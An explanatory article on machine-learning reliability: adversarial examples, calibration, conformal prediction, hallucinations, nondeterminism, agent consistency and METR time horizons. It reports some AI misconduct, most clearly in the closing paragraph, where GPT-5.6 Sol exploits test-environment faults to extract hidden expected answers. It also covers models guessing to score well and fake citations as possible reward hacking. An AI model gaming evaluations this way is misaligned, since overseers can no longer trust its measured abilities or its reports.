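Random changes of the same size almost entirely cancel out. If each input is equally likely to move up or down and every weight has a size of 0.01, z typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than with a chosen change. A model can therefore withstand ordinary camera noise well and still be vulnerable to a chosen change. The chosen change has a large effect because there are so many inputs. With only three inputs and weights of the same size, z could move by at most about 0.0001.

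Many deep networks, though not linear overall, behave almost linearly for small changes around a given input, so the calculation is a reasonable guide to why they are sensitive to such changes. It does not explain why an image altered to mislead one network often misleads another with a different design and parameters.

### Features that are real but fragile

To explain this, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain many patterns that people do not perceive and that predict the correct label well, but that a small alteration can reverse. They called these patterns non-robust features.

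In an invented example, a network has two features for telling cats from dogs. The first is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and is right for 90 per cent of pictures. The second is +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, and is right for 99 per cent. If a permitted alteration can shift either feature by 0.1, it can lower a typical cat's first feature to 0.9, which still indicates a cat, or its second to −0.05, which indicates a dog. A network trained only for accuracy will rely heavily on the second feature, because the training data contains no alterations designed to reverse it.

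To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each image so that a network would give it a particular wrong label, then trained new networks only on the altered images with those wrong labels. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabeled. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that the new networks still performed well on new, unaltered photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the labeled class. This would explain why one altered image can mislead several networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn the same fragile patterns.

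In one version of the training set, the visible object had no connection with the label. In another, the object consistently pointed to a wrong label, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that networks still learned the fragile features. Consistent with this, removing the fragile features from the training images made networks less vulnerable to alterations but also less accurate on ordinary photographs.

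These fragile features can keep predicting correctly on new photographs as long as nobody interferes with them, unlike shortcuts such as a hospital's markings on an X-ray, which stop working when the images come from elsewhere. Relying on fragile features is therefore a fault only if someone has a reason to interfere with them.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some altered images exploit a blind spot in one network's particular parameters, which the paper calls an "adversarial bug", rather than any predictive pattern in the data. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Training several networks and comparing their answers could expose a blind spot that only one of them has, but would be less useful against a fragile feature they all share. The experiments with mislabeled images show that fragile features exist and can mislead networks, but not that they account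 for every adversarial example.

The claim that people cannot perceive these patterns also has exceptions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes tests in which people guessed which labels a computer had given to adversarial images, and did much better than chance on most of them. This is weak evidence that people and networks share the same features, because guessing a computer's label for an image is easier than seeing the image that way oneself. But it suggests that some of the computer's mistakes follow a logic that people can recognise.

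### What defences achieve

The most direct defence is to include altered images in training. For each example, a program looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed version. This makes the network less likely to rely on features that such a change can reverse. It also slows training, and it can lower accuracy on ordinary images, as one would expect from the experiment that removed fragile features.

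Researchers compare defended networks by their robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when a program searches for a harmful change within a fixed limit. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not been able to get much above 70 per cent on RobustBench, a widely used benchmark for robust accuracy. True robust accuracy could be lower, because a better search might find harmful changes that the benchmark's program missed.

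Certified defences replace the search with a proof that no change within the limit can alter the network's answer for a given image. For a linear model, the proof is one line of arithmetic. The sum z cannot change sign as long as every input changes by less than:

size of z / sum of the sizes of the weights

With z at −3 and the weights from the earlier example, the limit is 3 / 1,505, or about half of the smallest step in brightness. The certificate is valid but useless, because any real change is larger. Training can produce networks with wider limits. But for deep networks the proof has to account for every layer, and the National Academies say such methods do not scale to large networks.

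A certificate also covers only the kind of change it specifies. Many limit the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit of 0.5 allows a change of half the range to a single value, or of about a third of a brightness step to all 150,528 values. A sticker on a road sign that changes 1,000 values by half their range has a norm of about 16, far above that limit. Researchers have shown that such stickers can mislead vision systems in the real world. Even within the limit, the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so it can cover a wrong answer, such as a stop sign classified as an advertisement.

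For many safety-critical systems, accidental changes such as fog or a worn road sign matter more than deliberate attacks. The National Academies point out that a simple limit on pixel changes often cannot describe accidental changes. Fog alters almost every pixel by a large amount, but a driver can still recognise a road sign through it.

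## Whether a model's confidence can be trusted

If a model's confidence dropped whenever the model was likely to be wrong, a person or a backup system could take over, and errors on foggy road signs and unusual patients would do less harm. The infection alert's threshold also depends on a score of 5 per cent meaning a 5 per cent risk.

### Checking scores against outcomes

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things actually happen. Among patients with a score of 10 per cent, about one in ten should turn out to be ill. Nobody can check this for a single patient, who either becomes ill or doesn't, so the test needs groups of patients with similar scores. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose an alert gives only three different scores, and the hospital compares them with the outcomes of 1,000 patients:

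| Score | Patients | Ill | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 8 | 1% | 1 point |
| 10% | 150 | 9 | 6% | 4 points |
| 40% | 50 | 13 | 26% | 14 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of cases × |average score − actual rate|)

Here the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 14 = 2.1 percentage points. The largest gap, 14 points, is among the patients most at risk, but they are only 5 per cent of the total and add 0.7 points to the ECE. A low ECE can therefore hide a large error where it matters most. Real scores take many values, so researchers have to sort them into bins first. The result depends partly on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues note in *ConfidenceBench* (2026).

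A model that is well calibrated overall can also underestimate risk for one group and overestimate it for another. If half the patients with a score of 10 per cent have just had surgery and their true risk is 16 per cent, while the other half have a true risk of 4 per cent, the average is right but the score is too low for the surgical patients and too high for the rest.

### Good rankings with bad probabilities

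Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to the cases that turn out to be positive. The AUC measures this ability and is 0.80 for the alert in the table, counting ties as half. The hospital could replace the three scores with 1, 6 and 26 per cent, which would reduce the ECE on these patients to zero. The AUC would stay at 0.80, because the order of the patients would not change. An alert that gave everyone a score of 3 per cent would also have an ECE of zero, since 30 of the 1,000 patients were ill, but its AUC would be 0.5 and it would be useless for choosing whom to visit.

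A current language model can do much better on one of these two properties than on the other. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to resolve. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, the model's average estimate was 62 per cent, but it resolved only nine, or 10 per cent. The ECE was 51 points. The AUC was 0.71, so the estimates were still somewhat informative. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 per cent or higher, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to measure the AUC precisely, and some of them relied on related proofs. A mathematician could reasonably use such estimates to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict whether the attempt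 will succeed.

### Too little data, or an uncertain world

Two patients can have the same score of 10 per cent for different reasons. Suppose the records contain 10 patients with the first patient's combination of signs, one of whom was ill. The first patient's true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent. If the records also contain 10,000 patients with the second patient's signs, 1,000 of whom were ill, the second patient's risk is almost certainly between 9 and 11 per cent. More records would narrow the estimate for the first patient but would not help with the second, because patients with identical signs have different outcomes.

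Researchers call uncertainty from too little data epistemic, and uncertainty in the world itself aleatoric. The boundary between them depends on what the model receives as input. Suppose several patients look identical in their records, but only some will become ill. More records of the same kind wouldn't help the model predict which ones, but adding the results of a new blood test might.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, built a task called LifeEval in which the uncertainty in the world is known. They gave language models a person's sex and the age the person had already reached. Each model had to guess the age at death and give the probability that its guess was right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables show how likely any such guess is to be right:

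| | Average chance of being right | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible guesses | 56.8% | – | – |
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 3.7 points |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 15.0 points |

Even with perfect knowledge of the life tables, a guess would have a 43 per cent chance of being wrong. The chat models guessed almost as well as the reasoning models, but greatly underestimated how much lifespans vary.

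Engineers can look for epistemic uncertainty in an ordinary classifier by training several copies with different random seeds. The copies' predictions tend to differ where training data is sparse. Agreement is weaker evidence, because copies that share an inductive bias or a shortcut can all make the same mistake.

### Overconfidence in 2017 and now

Neural networks became more accurate in the 2010s, but the probabilities they gave became less reliable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy (expected calibration error, or ECE) of 4.9 percentage points. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5 points because it was far too confident.

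As with the alert fitted to four patients, training can keep reducing the loss by making a network more confident, even after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. In one training run that Guo and colleagues followed, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the loss on those images rose. They found that calibration was worse in larger networks and in those trained with weaker penalties on large weights, but they did not claim to have proved the cause.

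They also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides the sum z by a number T before turning it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-back examples. If T is 2, a sum of 4 gives a probability of 88 per cent instead of 98. The temperature setting used when sampling text performs the same operation. This correction reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3 and left its accuracy unchanged, because every image kept the same most likely label. The correction holds only for cases from the same distribution as the held-back examples. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse after the distribution changed.

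A language model's written confidence can differ from the probabilities it gives to tokens. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

Michael and colleagues tested written confidence in 11 models released up to mid-2025. Across six sets of questions, the models were right 79 per cent of the time, but their average confidence was 88 per cent. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as guessing a lifespan to within one year, where their average confidence was 34 per cent and the true chance of being right was about 10 per cent. They were often underconfident on easy questions. The researchers note that any confidence score that follows accuracy only loosely will show this pattern.

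ConfidenceBench covers somewhat newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions include some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and stating 25 per cent confidence each time scores 0.1875.

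Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, where lower is better. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, which scores 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, did worst at 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. An honest guesser is perfectly calibrated yet scores much worse than a model that is always right and always certain, which scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question despite its good score.

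Large networks therefore need not be as overconfident as the ResNet of 2017, but a newer or more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. A hospital would have to measure calibration for the specific model and kind of question.

### Ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, does not need calibrated probabilities. It turns a model's prediction into a range, and the user decides in advance how often the range should contain the truth. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days patients will stay, and wants ranges that are right 80 per cent of the time. It takes nine past patients who were not in the training data and lists how many days each prediction was off, from smallest to largest:

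0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0, 3.5

For n such calibration cases and a target coverage c, the method uses the kth smallest error, where:

k = (n + 1) × c, rounded up

Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 2.0 days. If the model predicts a stay of 5 days for a new patient, the range is 3 to 7 days.

The method works because of a simple fact about rankings. Suppose the nine old patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the ten could have arrived is equally probable. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, and in that case it is no larger than 2.0 days. The general guarantee is:

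chance that the range contains the true value ≥ c

This holds for any model, but a poor model will have large errors and therefore wide ranges. For a classifier, the method produces a set of labels. If the calibration cases give the hospital a minimum probability of 0.3 for including a diagnosis, a patient with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 for three diagnoses gets a set containing the first two.

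The guarantee holds on average over both the new cases and the random choice of calibration cases. With nine calibration patients, the long-run coverage of the hospital's ranges could easily be 12 points above or below 80 per cent. With 1,000, the typical deviation is about 1 point.

A guarantee that a model's predicted ranges will contain the true value 80 per cent of the time holds only on average across patients. Suppose the model predicts length of stay in hospital, and 90 per cent of patients are routine while 10 per cent have complications. If the ranges contain the true length of stay for 88 per cent of the routine patients but only 8 per cent of the complicated ones, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 8 = 80 per cent. This meets the guarantee, even though the ranges are nearly always wrong for the patients who most need planning. A doctor who knows that a patient has complications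 should not rely on the 80 per cent figure.

A distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new patients are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. If the hospital uses the same ranges on a ward where half the patients have complications, coverage falls to 48 per cent. The hospital can calibrate separately for each group, which restores the guarantee within groups that it knows about and can identify. For 95 per cent coverage, each group then needs at least 19 cases of its own, because with fewer the formula requires an error larger than any on the list.

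### Generating falsehoods and recognising them

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain such errors by comparing two tasks, generating statements and sorting them into valid and false. In the sorting test, half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are falsehoods chosen at random. A language model can do this test if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. If the training text contains no errors, then:

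rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual share of the training distribution.

The model can fail the sorting test in two ways, and both lead it to generate falsehoods. If it accepts a falsehood, it gives it a probability above 1/E and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, the rejected statements must still have the right total probability, so the missing probability must go to other rejected statements. The valid statements among them can hold at most V/E, and falsehoods get the rest.

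For a birthday that the training text never mentions, there are 365 possible statements, of which 364 are false. A model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the true one. It gets the valid half of the test wrong, so its sorting error rate is one half, and δ is zero because it accepts nothing. By the formula, at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, of the dates it generates will be wrong. A date named at random is wrong 364 times in 365, also 99.7 per cent.

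A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text very poorly, and pretraining rewards imitation. In this argument, calibration means that the generated text has the right mix of statements, so a calibrated model can still invent a birthday. If its written confidence were also calibrated, it would have to give the date a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

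### Facts that appear only once

Language models cannot know a birthday that their training text never mentions, but they rarely get national capitals wrong, because the text repeats them constantly. For arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, the share that appear exactly once can be used to estimate how many never appear, just as engineers can estimate how many kinds of road scene are missing from their data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

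The exact theorem is weaker for small data sets. With N training examples and a share s of facts that appear once, it states with 99 per cent probability that:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20 per cent and each person has 364 possible wrong dates, a calibrated model's minimum error rate is about 8 per cent with a million training examples and 19 per cent with a billion. Both figures assume error-free training text, so real models could do worse. The figures apply only to pretraining, and developers use later training partly to remove such errors.

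### Why a test-taker should guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive those later stages because of how developers grade their models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so even an answer with a 1 per cent chance of being right had a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three-quarters of the questions wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

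The researchers propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is confident enough. This rule has the same form as the one for the infection alert's threshold, with the penalty representing the harm of a mistake.

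| Target t | Penalty | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Expected score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested this on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the target rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always wrote "I don't know". This means that more than a quarter of the answers each model gave were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. All four models date from 2025, and the researchers used default settings, so the results don't show which company's model is best or how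 newer ones would perform.

The same experiment tested a simple safeguard in which models answered each question twice, compared the answers and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high benchmark score would have left it out. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where declining has no advantage over guessing, the models used the comparison to choose the better answer.

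### Objections to the incentive argument

The experiment shows that different grading would favour a safeguard, but it does not show that existing grading caused the hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but do not separate their effects by experiment. Training on human preferences could also be a source. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so a model could learn to repeat a user's false belief even if no benchmark rewarded guessing.

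Changing the score may also be harder than the formula suggests. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train a model on stated targets failed to make it behave differently for different targets, and proposes a new training method to fix this. More encouragingly, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models with only 4 billion parameters can be calibrated about as well as leading ones. Small models may have an easier task, since recognising a complete lack of knowledge is simpler than judging partial knowledge.

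Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too coarse for many real uses. A biography can contain one wrong date or twenty, and a wrong elevator capacity is more dangerous than a wrong acronym. Web search reduces hallucinations, but when a search finds nothing, ordinary grading still rewards guessing.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that it is, partly because some problems have no general solution. For example, no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, so a model that always answers yes or no to this question must be wrong in infinitely many cases. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the conclusion because a model can decline to answer, a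 case the proof does not cover. Such a model could avoid every false claim about whether programs stop, but the more often it declined, the less it would help programmers.

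## Repeated runs and long tasks

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same birthday three times, it gave three different dates. A trained infection alert doesn't vary like this, because its parameters and the patient's measurements determine the score. A language model's output varies mainly because software draws each token at random.

Engineers can remove this kind of randomness. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, fixing the seed of the random number generator makes the software repeat the same draws. Setting the temperature to zero makes it always pick the most probable token. In practice, the same request can still produce different text.

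### Why answers vary without random sampling

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A language model adds up thousands of numbers for every token. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the order of the additions can depend on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason outputs vary at a temperature of zero. The same batch would give the same result every time, but users don't control how many other people are using the server.

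These rounding differences are tiny. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the most likely token varied in four small language models. The typical variation was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points with one common 16-bit number format, and below 0.1 points with another that keeps three more binary digits. But a tiny difference can change which token the model chooses when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. The model then continues from a different text, and the answers from two runs can drift further apart.

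Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, but when two tool calls are almost equally likely, the same kind of variation could lead an agent to take quite different actions. Longer outputs contain more of these near-ties, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that models with shorter answers vary less for this reason.

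When the company made the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that developers of serving software have begun to adopt the method. It also cites evidence that numerical differences during training can change a model about as much as a new random seed does. A hospital that retrained its alert with the original seed might therefore still get a different model.

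An agent that gives the same answer on every run can still be wrong. If it misreads a refund policy, it will make the same mistake every time, which makes the fault easier to find but no less harmful to customers.

### What an average hides

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p each time it tries a task, and the runs are independent. Over k runs:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

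chance of success in every run = p^k

An average success rate of 80 per cent is compatible with very different results over five runs:

| Agent | Average success | At least once in five runs | In all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, always fails on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first agent is better for a programmer who can run five attempts through a reliable test and keep one that passes. The second is better for an airline that wants to treat customers alike when they make the same request. The airline can also find out which tasks the second agent fails and give those to people. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting both a system's average success rate and how often it succeeds in all of its attempts.

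Real agents fall between these extremes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance on each task in the mixed third, it would succeed in all five runs on about 34 per cent of the tasks. If it had a 50 per cent chance on every task, it would do so on only 3 per cent.

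### Errors over many steps

A long task is like a series of runs that must all succeed. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. Raising it to 80 per cent would require each step to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time. Changing the assumptions makes a large difference:

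| Assumption about 100 steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Each step succeeds 99% of the time, with no corrections | 37% |
| The agent notices and repairs nine out of ten errors | 90% |
| Half the tasks have no errors, and steps in the other half succeed 98% of the time | 57% |
| Success per step falls from 99% to 98% after step 50 | 22% |

Correcting mistakes helps agents most on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on long tasks, attributes agents' progress mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A programming agent can run a test, read the error message and try again. It can't recover as easily from an error that produces no message, or from deleting the only copy of a file.

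Agents can also do worse than the simple calculation suggests, because a mistake can make later ones more likely. Pan and colleagues describe agents that rely on outdated notes in their memory, skip checks, retry without limit or ask for help too late. In 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after the chatbot behaved erratically in long ones.

Adding a second agent to check the first helps less if both use the same model. Suppose the first makes a serious error in 10 per cent of tasks and the second misses 10 per cent of serious errors. If the misses don't depend on the kind of error, 1 per cent of tasks end with an undetected serious error. If the second agent misses every kind of error the first makes, 10 per cent do. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure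 rates underestimates the risk that both fail.

### Twelve measures of reliability

The most detailed study of these problems is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

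The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used only the 26 τ-bench tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

Every agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, then repeated the tasks with changes. They reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and altered details such as date formats and the names of tool settings. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work. A language model then checked the transcripts for broken rules. From these runs, the researchers calculated twelve measures:

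| Property | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, used the same types of action, took them in the same order, and used similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy fell when tools failed, formats changed or the request had different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, and the Brier score |
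| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how much harm the violations did |

For outcome consistency, p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, and the score is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Robustness is the accuracy with a change divided by the accuracy without it, up to a maximum of 1. If rewording requests lowers accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent, robustness is 0.75.

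The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent could still have an excellent average. Their safety score is:

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

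### More accurate, but only slightly more reliable

Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes.

Outcome consistency remained low in all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same types of action in each run but take them in a different order. Their computing use also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

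Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. A customer who writes "end my plan" might get a different result from one who writes "cancel my subscription".

The clearest progress was in calibration and following rules. The confidence that newer models stated was closer to their actual success rate, particularly for Claude models. On τ-bench, newer models also became better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they had completed correctly, but on GAIA they hardly improved at this, and some of the latest models got worse. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare.

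Low consistency may partly reflect progress on difficult tasks. If older models always failed a task and a new one succeeds half the time, the consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0, even though the new model is more useful. The researchers also couldn't set the temperature of reasoning models, so they used the default settings. Some of the variation in those models could come from ordinary sampling, which makes comparisons with models at a temperature of zero less fair.

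The overall score has the opposite bias, because the Brier score improves with accuracy as well as calibration. A perfectly calibrated agent that gives every task the same confidence scores 0.84 for predictability if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and 0.95 if it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Rising accuracy alone should therefore have lifted overall reliability somewhat, which makes the small improvement more striking.

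Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers used one set of surrounding software for each. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and the language model that judged safety can make mistakes. A temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the setting that gives the best accuracy. Five runs are enough to show large variations but not to catch rare failures, since an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of passing all five.

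### Would greater capability be enough?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate measures of reliability are still needed because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and developers keep moving on to harder ones. They accept the objection that sufficiently capable models would make these measures unnecessary, since a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and would be perfectly calibrated if it always stated full confidence.

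Arithmetic supports both sides. Each failed run can spoil the record of only one task, so over five runs:

share of tasks with five successes ≥ 1 − 5 × (1 − average success rate)

If a system attempts each task five times and succeeds in 99 per cent of all attempts, it must succeed every time on at least 95 per cent of the tasks. With an average of 90 per cent, that minimum falls to 50 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is zero. Accuracy therefore guarantees consistency only when it is very high. Even then, accuracy on one wording of a request doesn't show how the system will perform on another.

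Greater consistency is not always desirable. Someone using a chatbot to think of names for a shop wants different suggestions each time. Rabanser and colleagues allow users to leave out measures that don't suit their purpose, and argue that the more independently an agent acts, the more reliable it needs to be. An assistant that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks can still be useful if a person checks its work, but may be unacceptable if it issues refunds unsupervised.

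### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

METR's measurements show much faster progress. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that an agent has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds four times out of five. Both horizons describe how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

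Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's 50 per cent horizon as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours.

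METR calculates both horizons by fitting a logistic curve to an agent's results on tasks of different lengths. If the curve for Mythos Preview passes through 50 per cent at 16 hours and 80 per cent at 4 hours, then for a task of t hours:

odds of success = 16 / t

A 4-hour task has odds of success of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A 99 per cent success rate requires odds of 99 to 1, which the curve reaches for tasks of about 10 minutes. This is only an illustration, because nobody has checked that the curve holds so far from its middle. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

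The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is no evidence of reliable performance. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he accepts that the 80 per cent chart has the same general shape, but at a much lower level. METR is more optimistic, and expects from this similarity that horizons at higher success rates will grow in a similar way. If METR is right, an agent's chance of completing any particular task will keep rising, even though the agent will remain unreliable on the longest tasks it attempts. This is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' results, which separate consistency from success rate.

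The latest time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks in its collection were designed to take 16 hours or more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the test environment, such as by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Depending on how METR counted these attempts, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours.

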